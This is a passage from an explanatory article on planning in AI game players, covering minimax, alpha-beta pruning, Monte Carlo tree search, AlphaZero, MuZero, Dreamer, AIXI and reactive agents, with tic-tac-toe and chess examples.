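# Artificial general intelligence as a planning agent: reasoning about and controlling a game instead of reacting to it

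## What separates planning from reacting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that does one job well. Planning is one of those abilities. A system plans when it forms possible courses of action, judges them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. Researchers often study planning in games because games have definite rules and a clear outcome, and because a good opponent punishes a player who does not look ahead. Chess engines, neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights) and language models (neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next) all play games, but they differ a good deal in how much they look ahead and how much they respond directly to the current position.

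Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People still disagree about what would count as AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI systems, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties.

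The word "efficiently" in the ARC Prize Foundation's definition favours players that plan. The foundation measures *action efficiency*, meaning how few moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. It counts moves but not private reasoning, so a player scores better by working things out first than by trying everything. The foundation names planning as one of four components of intelligence in an acting system, alongside exploring, modelling and setting goals. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning much less weight, listing it as one of five abilities within "on-the-spot reasoning", which makes up a tenth of their total score. On paper, a system that cannot plan could still reach 90%.

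### The parts of a game

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts. Two players, X and O, take turns marking squares on a three-by-three board, and the first to get three in a row wins.

The *state* of the game is the situation at one moment: which squares hold which marks, and whose turn it is. An *action* is anything a player may do in that state, which in tic-tac-toe means marking an empty square. One move by one player is a *ply*. The *opponent* is another player who also changes the state but wants a different result. The *goal* is the result a player is trying to achieve. O's goal is to win or, failing that, to draw.

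A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. It can be a table, a written program or a neural network. A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict how the game will change after an action. For tic-tac-toe, the model consists mostly of the rules, but it also needs some assumption about how the opponent will reply. The *value* of a state is an estimate of how good it is for a player, given the play expected to follow. If a win for O counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position in which O can force a draw but not a win has the value 0 for O.

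A policy π turns a state s into an action, a = π(s). A world model f turns a state and an action into a predicted next state, s′ = f(s, a). The simplest planner tries every legal action in its model and picks the one whose predicted state has the highest value, V(f(s, a)). A planner that looks further ahead applies the model again to s′ and works through the opponent's possible replies and its own answers to them before choosing. This is called *search*. A *reactive player* chooses its move from the present situation, without predicting and comparing future consequences.

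A planner, like a reactive player, ends up with one action for each state, so from the outside both are policies. They differ in how they compute the move from the state, and an observer who has only a record of the moves may be unable to tell which kind of player made them.

### One position, played two ways

Suppose X opens at a1, O takes the centre at b2, and X takes the opposite corner at c3. It is O's turn.

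| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | X |
| **2** | | O | |
| **1** | X | | |

One O player follows the rule of winning if possible, otherwise blocking, and otherwise taking a corner. The rule is sensible because a corner lies on three lines and an edge square on only two, which usually makes corners worth more. In this position O cannot win immediately, and X threatens nothing because O's mark at b2 is between the two X's. The player therefore takes a corner, such as a3.

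Another O player runs through its options in a world model before it moves. Six squares are empty, but the board is symmetrical, so there are only two distinct choices, a corner or an edge. The player simulates how the game could continue after each one.

| Ply | O takes a corner | O takes an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O a3, threatening c1 | O b3, threatening b1 |
| 5 | X c1, threatening b1 and c2 | X b1, threatening c1 |
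| 6 | O b1, blocking one threat | O c1, threatening a3 |
| 7 | X c2 wins | X a3, threatening a2 |
| 8 | | O a2, threatening c2 |
| 9 | | X c2, draw |

The corner loses because X's block at c1 creates two threats, in row 1 and in column c, and O can stop only one of them. The edge move also makes a threat that X must block, but that block gives X only one threat, which O can stop. (A move like this, which leaves the opponent one acceptable reply or very few, is a *forcing move*.) The corner is worth −1 to O and the edge 0, so the player that looks ahead takes the edge and draws.

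The rule-following player applied its rule correctly, blocking when there was something to block and otherwise taking a corner. The loss was four plies away, but the rule depends only on the current board. Looking one ply ahead would not have helped much either, because a3 makes a threat and so looks like a good move.

If the rule says "take an edge" instead of "take a corner", it draws this game with the same moves as the planner, but it loses another. When X opens at a1 and O answers on the edge at b1, X takes the centre, O has to block at c3, and X plays a2, threatening to win at both a3 and c2.

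### Two ways to define planning

So one correct edge move does not show that a player planned. The evidence needed depends on whether a researcher defines planning by mechanism or by effect. A system plans by the first definition if it simulates possible futures and uses them to choose what to do, and by the second if its behaviour shows foresight, whatever process produces it.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), by Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, considers a hypothetical neural network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, but without any explicit look-ahead. This raises the question of whether a definition of planning should exclude such a network. Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural signs that planning should produce, regardless of how a system works inside.

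- **Generalisation.** A planner should cope with situations it has never met. A network will struggle to predict the value of every possible chess position directly, whereas a planner can start from the position on the board and work outwards. Guez and colleagues used randomly generated puzzles with so many possible layouts that memorising them would not be feasible.
- **Learning from little data.** The rules of chess are much easier to learn than the value of every chess position. A system that has the rules can compute values when it needs them, and so should need fewer examples.
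- **Benefit from extra thinking time.** More computation before a move should lead to better play, above all in games where a player cannot take back a mistake. The corner rule gives a3 after a second and gives a3 after an hour.

These tests work on any system, including one whose internals nobody can inspect, and the group found all three marks in a network with no search program, mainly on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But the evidence is indirect, a problem neuroscientists also face with animals. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* lists several strategies that can produce behaviour consistent with planning, such as learning by trial and error which actions bring reward in the long run, or repeating what the animal did last time in the same place. A behavioural test separates planning from these habits only if it puts the player in a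 situation where planning would lead to a different move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) return to defining planning by its mechanism, but they require less than earlier researchers did. Many older definitions require an explicit world model, a distinct component that predicts the next state. Bush and colleagues require only that the system predict the consequences of future actions by some method. They say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and takes actions influenced by those plans.

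Each condition excludes a different kind of player. An O player that answers every board from a fixed rule forms no plans. One that lists possible sequences of moves and takes the first has formed plans but not evaluated them. A third player might work out correctly that a3 loses, then play a3 anyway because the corner rule determines its move. Its calculations would look like planning to anyone who inspected them, but they would not affect the game.

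That last case is why evidence of mechanism has to be causal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) makes this point for language models. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word or idea causes the model both to produce it later and to write a context that fits it. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans in this sense already represents *accountant*, and for that reason writes *an* instead of *a*. Some earlier researchers had taken it as a sign of planning if they could read a model's future words from its internal activity. The paper objects that a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does no planning, yet an observer could predict its output many steps ahead from its internals.

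Researchers have not settled on either kind of definition, and some use both. Burnell and colleagues say that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how, but they also describe planning as building up and pruning a kind of decision tree, which is a mechanism. The choice of definition hardly matters for a system that will only ever play one familiar game, because the perfect imitator gets the same results as the planner it copies. It matters more for AGI as the ARC Prize Foundation defines it, because that definition concerns skills the system has not yet acquired, and an imitator may have no examples of them to copy.

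### Planning in advance and planning at the board

The imitator also raises the question of when planning happens. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or marked X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A computer can look ahead from every legal arrangement to the end of the game and store the best move in a table. It can then play without searching, by looking up the current board and making the stored move. The computer is then purely reactive during play, but no opponent can beat it because the table contains the results of earlier planning.

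Bush and colleagues reserve the word "planning" for what happens at the moment of decision. This distinction is useful because training can build the results of extensive foresight into a policy without giving the policy any means of looking ahead. This is one reason a reactive player can be very strong. Another is that it responds quickly, which matters in fast games, where a planner may find a better move too late to use it.

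Brain research describes a similar trade-off. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, search adapts easily to new environments but is slow when a decision is due. In a familiar environment, the connections between neurons can store the structure of the problem, which would let the brain evaluate many possible futures quickly and in parallel. This proposal doesn't fit neatly into a simple split between planning and habit, because the brain would still be evaluating possible futures, only faster.

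A table of stored moves becomes unreliable when the rules of the game change. If three in a row now loses, the table still contains moves for the old game, with no indication of which are now wrong. A player that looks ahead only has to change how it scores a finished board, and can then search as before. Chess also has too many positions to store in a table, so a reactive chess player has to respond to most positions based on their similarity to positions from its training.

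Many systems both plan and react. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models (2025)* reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, planned its answer to some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which it would do. In some cases it planned towards a wrong answer. Planning is only as good as the predictions behind it. In tic-tac-toe, an O player whose world model left out the diagonals could search the whole game and still lose to three Xs on a diagonal.

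### When the opponent does something else

Even a player with a plan needs to be able to react to play well, as the same tic-tac-toe position shows.

O has looked ahead and played b3. The plan continues with X blocking at b1 and O answering at c1. Suppose X overlooks the threat and plays a3 instead. If O still plays c1, X completes column a at a2 and wins. O could have won at b1, but lost by following a plan that was correct when O made it.

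This problem can be easy to miss when a plan is defined as a sequence of actions. A sequence may be enough in a puzzle where nothing moves unless the player moves it, but a plan against an opponent needs a response to each possible reply. After b3, that plan is short: if X plays b1, play c1; otherwise, play b1 and win. Larger games have too many branches to write down, so a practical player plans, makes one move, looks at what happened, and plans again. The ARC Prize Foundation's account of planning includes changing course after feedback or an unexpected result.

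A surprise is also evidence about the world model. O expected X to block, and X did not. X may be a weaker player than O assumed, in which case O might do better in the next game by setting traps than by playing safe. In an unfamiliar game, O may have misunderstood a rule and need to recheck every plan that relied on it.

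## Looking ahead by search

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, as a tic-tac-toe program can, because there are far too many. Instead, it looks ahead a limited number of moves, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and works back from those estimates to choose a move. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. IBM's Deep Blue used the same combination when it beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

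### Minimax

A player using the *minimax* rule assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the player, and chooses the move whose worst reply does the least harm. If a position has three possible moves and each allows three replies, a program looking two plies ahead scores the nine positions it reaches, with higher scores being better for the player.

| Player's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
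|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent would pick the lowest number in each row, so the player picks the row whose lowest number is highest, which is A, worth 4. Row B has the best single result and the best average, but choosing it would get the player only 2 against a good opponent.

With f as the world model, the rule has three parts:

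- On the player's turn, V(s) is the largest V(f(s, a)) over all legal actions a.
- On the opponent's turn, V(s) is the smallest V(f(s, a)) over all legal actions a.
- At the depth limit, or when the game is over, V(s) is the evaluation of the position.

A deeper search alternates the first two parts, starting from the last ply and working back to the first. The result depends heavily on where the search stops. If a program stops just after its queen takes a pawn, the position looks a pawn better, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and the simplest fix is to search deeper.

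### Alpha-beta pruning and the cost of depth

If each position has b legal moves, a search of d plies reaches b^d positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives about 1.5 million positions after four plies and 2.25 trillion after eight. Each further ply multiplies the work by 35, so a computer 35 times as fast can search only one ply deeper in the same time.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same move as minimax while evaluating fewer positions. In the table above, suppose the program works from left to right and from top to bottom. After evaluating row A, it has found that the player can get at least 4. The first reply to B is worth 2, so B can be worth at most 2, because the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value. B is therefore worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies.

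The method takes its name from two numbers that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the value the player can already guarantee, and beta is the value the opponent can already hold the player to. The program stops examining a position once its value is certain to be at most alpha or at least beta. One side then has an alternative earlier in the tree that is at least as good, so skipping the rest of the branch cannot change the value of the best move.

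How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. In row C the damaging reply comes last, so the program must evaluate all three replies, for a total of seven positions out of nine. If it had tried that reply first, it would have needed only five. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs roughly 2 × b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. For eight plies of chess that means about three million instead of 2.25 trillion, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same work. Chess programs get a good order through *iterative deepening*. They search to depth one, then two, then three, and at each stage they first try the moves that did best at the stage before.

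The free chess engine Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are less safe. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) describe two kinds in *Chess AI*. In forward pruning, the engine drops a branch that looks unlikely to matter, for instance because a position evaluates far below what the player can get elsewhere. In late move reductions, it searches the moves near the end of its list less deeply, assuming it has put the better moves first. Either shortcut can hide a good move for a time, but the engine eventually finds it, because it stops forward pruning beyond a certain depth and the reductions matter less as the search deepens.

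Stockfish's evaluation has changed more than its search. Up to version 11, programmers wrote it by hand from chess concepts such as piece activity. Version 12 introduced a small neural network that the developers had trained to predict what the old evaluation would return after a search of moderate depth. The network takes about twice as long per position as the old formula, but Maharaj and colleagues compare it to a multiplier on search depth, because each evaluation already reflects some looking ahead.

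### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax worked much less well in the board game Go, which has far more legal moves than chess and positions that are hard to score by formula. In 2006 researchers introduced *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples lines of play instead of trying to cover them all. Plaat, who began his career with minimax, recalls how strange it was for a search to skip moves deliberately, since a harmless-looking move can start a deep attack. Programs that used the method nevertheless played Go much better.

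Monte Carlo tree search has two advantages over minimax, according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025). It can judge a position by playing simulated games to the end and counting the wins, so it needs no hand-written evaluation. It also builds an uneven tree, searching promising lines deeply and the others only a little.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, replaced the simulated games with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, called a *prior*, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The prior is a first guess at how good the move is. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so volunteers built an open-source version for chess, Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela.

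The search repeats four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times for one move.

The first step is selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, and at each position s it follows the action a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT formula. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has found after move a, from the point of view of the side making the move. P(s, a) is the prior. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from position s. C sets the amount of exploration and grows slowly as the search continues. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

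Suppose the program has made 100 visits, and C is 1.25.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.194 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.179 | 0.229 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average, because it has examined B much less. Move C had one bad result, so the program sets it aside for now. C's bonus grows as the program examines the other moves, so the program will try C again, but if that result is also bad, it will leave C for even longer before the next try.

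Next, in the expansion step, the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and the program adds it. In the evaluation step, the network gives priors for the new position's moves and a value for the position itself. In the backup step, the program carries that value back up the path and updates every visit count and average. It reverses the sign at alternate plies because what is good for one side is bad for the other. If the new position below B is worth 0.40 to the player, B's average rises from 0.05 to about 0.067, because the new value is averaged with the 20 earlier results.

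When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes for Leela. The visit count is more reliable than the average value, because a move can have a high average from only two or three lucky visits. Leela stops searching early if no other move can still pass the leading move's visit count.

AlphaZero backs up an average, whereas minimax backs up the best or worst case. In the nine-position table, a search that sampled the replies equally would have preferred B, whose average is 5.67. AlphaZero usually avoids this mistake because it also applies the selection formula on the opponent's turns, so visits concentrate on the reply worth 2 and B's average falls towards 2. But that takes time. Averaging can also make the search undervalue a move that wins by only one narrow path, because the losing lines around that path hold the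 average down until the search has found it and visited it often.

### Training on the search's own results

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so at first its priors and values are useless. The program improves them by playing against itself. For each position in a game it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and at the end it records the result z as 1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

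(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for the position and p(a) is its prior for move a. The first term shrinks as the value gets closer to the actual result, and the second shrinks as the priors get closer to the visit shares. The third discourages very large weights, which helps the network generalize to positions outside its training data.

If the network gives a move a prior of 0.10 and the search ends up giving it 60% of the visits, training pushes the prior towards 0.60. In the next game, the search starts with that move and can use its visits to explore what follows. Better priors improve the search, which then provides better training targets. This loop requires a lot of computation. AlphaZero needed about 2.3 trillion evaluations to overtake Stockfish at chess. *Study and improvement of search algorithms* estimates that this would take more than 20 years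 on one high-end graphics card.

Some of the benefit of looking ahead therefore ends up in the network's weights, and some chess networks play at grandmaster level without search. In Go, search still adds a great deal. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings with and without search for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three-quarters of the available game points. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search, while the network alone, playing the move with the highest prior, reached 3,055.

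### Plaskett's Puzzle

A famous chess problem shows the different ways in which the two kinds of search fail. Gijs van Breukelen composed it around 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett presented it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it, while taking a break in the park.

White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen, but promoting it immediately does not win. White must first check twice with a knight, then check with the bishop and let Black's king take the knight. White then promotes, and Black wins the new queen with a knight. White has only a bishop and one pawn left against a much larger force, but still wins because Black's king is caught at the edge of the board and the bishop repeatedly threatens mate. Black can delay this only by promoting two pawns to knights. For most of the solution, a program that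 counts pieces will rate White as losing badly.

Maharaj and colleagues gave the problem to Stockfish 14 and Leela. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the checkmate, so their main comparison used a corrected version in which White mates by force. Stockfish found the mate after searching about 1.9 billion positions, while Leela had not found it after searching 60 million.

Leela runs a much larger network than Stockfish and examines far fewer positions per second, so those totals don't mean that Stockfish had more computing power. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), on hardware that the organisers treat as comparable, Stockfish searched about 1,084 positions for each one Leela searched. By that standard, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in this test.

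Leela's visits went almost entirely to one wrong move.

| White's first move | Prior | Share of visits | Estimated chance of winning | Estimated moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight check on f6 (wins) | 7.40% | 0.36% | 4.86% | 63.7 |
| Knight takes pawn on e3 | 15.75% | 92.35% | 3.01% | 95.9 |
| Promote to a rook | 3.11% | 0.53% | 5.86% | 73.6 |

The network's priors are part of the cause, since they gave the capture about twice the probability of the winning check. But that alone does not explain 250 times as many visits, especially as the capture had the lowest estimated chance of winning of the three moves. Maharaj and colleagues point to a part of Leela's network that predicts how long the game will last. They suggest that once every move looked lost, the search concentrated on the one that would prolong the game most. This fits the figures, but they did not rerun the puzzle with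 that part switched off.

Correcting the error by search would also have taken a lot of computation, because White's advantage appears only at the very end of the winning line. A search that stops halfway along the line reaches a position where White has fewer pieces and records a bad result, which makes it less likely to try that line again.

The researchers then played the first move for Leela, and it found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed roughly 500 million from the same point. In the full test, Leela had searched only about 216,000 positions after the winning move, about 1/25 of the number it needed.

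Stockfish also nearly missed the answer. On the original version, it did not rank the winning move in its top five at depth 30, and it rated White more than three pawns behind. By depth 39, it ranked the move first and rated White more than five pawns ahead. On the corrected version, the mate is 29 plies away, but Stockfish had to reach a depth of about 40 to find it. The likely reason is late move reductions, meaning that the engine searches moves near the end of its list less deeply than the depth it reports. The bishop check gives up a knight, so it was probably near the end of the list.

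Without such shortcuts, though, Stockfish could not have solved the puzzle. Even with only ten legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, plain alpha-beta would have to examine about 10¹⁵ positions to search 29 plies, more than half a million times as many as Stockfish did.

*Impartial Games* (2022) describes another failure by Leela, which missed a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions. An alpha-beta engine would normally find it almost at once. The paper also describes a position where the search worked as intended. White could sacrifice the queen and mate in two, and the network preferred a different move, but the search turned to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. So a search can overrule a bad prior quickly when the reward is near, but it has trouble when the reward is far away and everything before it looks bad.

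Maharaj and colleagues suspect that Tal may have pictured the final checkmate first and then looked for a way to reach it. They propose that a program could similarly predict likely mating positions and direct its search towards them. It would still have to check every defence, since a player who starts from the desired ending can easily overlook a reply that prevents it.

### Chess engines in 2026

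Alpha-beta engines are still ahead at chess. Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists of 19 April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish also won TCEC Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, for its twelfth season title in a row. It beat Reckless, a newer engine, 59–41 in the final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela had lost the previous six finals to Stockfish but did not qualify for this one.

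Plaskett's Puzzle would also take Stockfish much less time now. Version 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, according to Stockfish's release notes. At that speed, searching 1.9 billion positions takes about four seconds. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), however, used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to produce crowded positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line.

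The two families have also borrowed from each other. Stockfish's developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored, and the new version gained up to 44 Elo points over the previous one. Stockfish, the current leader at chess, therefore combines a very fast alpha-beta search with evaluations that come partly from AlphaZero's method.

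Chess ranking may be the wrong measure of general intelligence. Many of Stockfish's shortcuts are specific to chess, and people spent decades refining them. AlphaZero used one method for three games, but it started with the rules of each, which a player in an unfamiliar situation may not have.

### Searching without the rules

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learns its world model from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its network has three parts:

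- The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
- The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

MuZero runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but through hidden states instead of real positions. To train the network, it takes a stretch of recorded play, starts from the first observation, and applies the recorded actions in order inside the model. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the result that followed, and the predicted policy with the visit counts from the search. Then it adjusts all three parts of the network together.

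The model only has to predict the three quantities that the search uses, not where the pieces will be or what the next frame will look like. This training never compares the hidden state with the board. In a video game with a detailed background, the model can therefore leave out everything that does not affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method could not run without a simulator. In the board games, MuZero had a little help with the rules because it received the list of legal moves in the real position, though not in the positions it predicted during search.

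A model of this kind is less useful than the rules when the goal changes, as in a version of tic-tac-toe where three in a row loses. MuZero would have to relearn its rewards and values, and its hidden states may lack details that matter only under the new goal.

### Learning in imagined play

An agent can also use a world model for practice. The Dreamer agents learn a model of their environment and train a policy entirely on play simulated by that model. In the real game, they follow the policy without searching. They plan in advance, like the program that fills a table of tic-tac-toe moves, but they have to learn the game first, and they store the result in a network.

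*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the fourth version, which learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without playing it during training. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools, dig for iron, smelt it and then mine deep underground. This takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen based on the images on the screen.

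Dreamer 4 first learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict how the video would continue, given the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a step such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, where reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that led to completed steps. Unlike MuZero's model, Dreamer 4's predicts what the world will look like, and a person can play inside it with a mouse and keyboard.

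In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, in 29% of its attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, had found them without human examples by learning from its own play in the real game. Practice in a model is most useful where real practice is slow or dangerous, such as with a robot that could break something.

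### How much search adds

MuZero uses search both to produce training targets and to choose moves, so its results alone do not show which use the benefit of search comes from. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) separated these uses in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure what it contributed. The tasks included Atari games, simulated bodies learning to move, Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board.

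In some versions of MuZero, the search only supplied targets for the policy. In others it also chose the actions while the agent gathered experience, and in the full version it chose them in the final test as well. Search helped most during training, by giving the policy better targets and leading the agent into more useful situations. After training, searching before each move usually added much less.

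The group also varied the search itself and found that shallow trees and simple simulated continuations did as well as more elaborate searches, except in the hardest reasoning tasks. Search alone did not make the agents good at situations that differed from their training, because it relies on the predictions of the model, the policy and the value network. If a new maze makes those predictions wrong, a longer search only adds more wrong predictions.

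Differences between the tasks may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the gap of more than 2,000 Elo points in AlphaGo Zero. In Go, a single move can decide the game many moves later, a network can't have seen most positions in training, and AlphaGo Zero searched with the exact rules. In many Atari games, a network can play well without search, and the learned model is less accurate than exact rules would be. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for longer before each move, it improved a lot in Go but only a little across the 57 Atari games.

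A strong player does not always need to search when choosing a move. Searching during play is useful when the situation is new enough that stored habits are unreliable, but the model is still accurate. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI concerns the case where the player must first learn an accurate model, and do so quickly.

### AIXI, the ideal planner

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed an answer to how well any player could do in an environment it knows nothing about, and he developed it in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that might be producing its experiences, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

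At step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It plans up to a final step m. Its choice is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each one ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards in that line of play, including all those the agent has already received. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the past, the shorter one counts eight times as much. As soon as a program predicts something that does not happen, it drops out.

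The rest of the formula is a tree search similar to minimax, which alternates between the player's best action and the opponent's reply that is worst for the player. AIXI replaces the opponent's reply with a weighted sum over everything the environment might do. Because this sum does not assume a hostile environment, AIXI would learn to give more weight to a mistake that an opponent regularly makes, and would choose actions that exploit it.

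No computer can run AIXI. To work out the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs produce the right output, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A computer could keep adding programs as they finish, but it could never calculate how much weight was still missing. Hutter also defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs. This version is computable but far too slow to use, because a limit of 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ programs.

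Rougher approximations do run. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models, and the search of the full tree with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Their agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the same idea to define intelligence. An agent's score is the reward it would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this reward.

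One objection is that "simpler" depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable language can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour that keeps earning some reward. For example, one of the shortest programs in a language might describe a world where the agent earns a modest reward for doing nothing, and any other action ends all reward forever. An AIXI that used this language would do nothing, and it would never discover its mistake because it would have to act to get the evidence. The choice of language can also push an agent's intelligence score close to the top or the bottom of the scale.

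The usual reply is that such languages are contrived, and that in an ordinary language the program for that world would be long, so AIXI would give it little weight. But there is no agreed definition of an "ordinary" language. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language matters little given enough data, because a program of fixed length can translate any general-purpose language into any other. This argument does not extend to an agent that acts, because its choices determine which data it gets and an early mistake may be permanent. AIXI is therefore an ideal planner only relative to a starting assumption about which worlds are simple, and the formula does not supply that assumption.

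## Planning in networks that have no search program

The neural networks of AlphaZero and MuZero can still play without their search programs, because they turn a position directly into a move. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) describe agents without a world model as purely reactive, in that after training they look up an action for the current state without reflecting on it. Ashton and Franklin argue that such agents can still act with intent, as people do when they act out of habit. But a network puts the position through many layers of arithmetic before it gives a move, whereas a table gives its answer in one step, and some of the network's arithmetic might amount to looking ahead.

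### A reaction for every situation

Researchers argued about a similar question in the 1980s, when robots were usually designed to build a model of the world, plan a sequence of actions and then carry it out. In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played the arcade game Pengo without making plans. The player in Pengo is a penguin who moves through a maze of ice blocks and has to avoid hostile bees or kill them by kicking blocks at them. Instead of keeping a model of the maze, Pengi described things in terms of what it was doing, such as "the bee I am chasing", and used simple rules to choose its next action from what it saw.

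In the same year, Marcel Schoppers proposed the *universal plan*, which gives a robot a reaction for every situation it could meet on the way to a goal. A computer works out the reactions in advance, as it does for the complete tic-tac-toe table. If someone knocks over the blocks a robot is stacking, the robot doesn't need a new plan, because it already has a reaction for the new situation.

Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that tables listing an action for every situation grow exponentially. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can meet up to 2ⁿ situations, which is 1,024 for ten sensors and more than a billion for 30. A much shorter program could replace some of these tables, but not most of them. With only two actions to choose from, there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to fill in the table, and programs of k bits can reproduce at most 2^k of them. With 30 sensors, almost every possible table therefore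 needs a program of about a billion bits.

Chapman replied that the tables a robot needs are not typical ones, because the world has structure that a short program can use. Ginsberg's example was a set of lettered blocks that a robot has to stack so that they spell FRUITCAKE. Nine blocks can form 4,596,553 different arrangements of stacks, and a tenth block raises the number to 58,941,091. Yet a few rules can build the tower from any of them, starting with the E at the bottom:

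- If a wrong block stands on the finished part of the tower, move the top block of that stack to the table.
- Otherwise, find the next block that the tower needs. If there are blocks on top of it, move the highest one to the table.
- If the next block is free, put it in its place.

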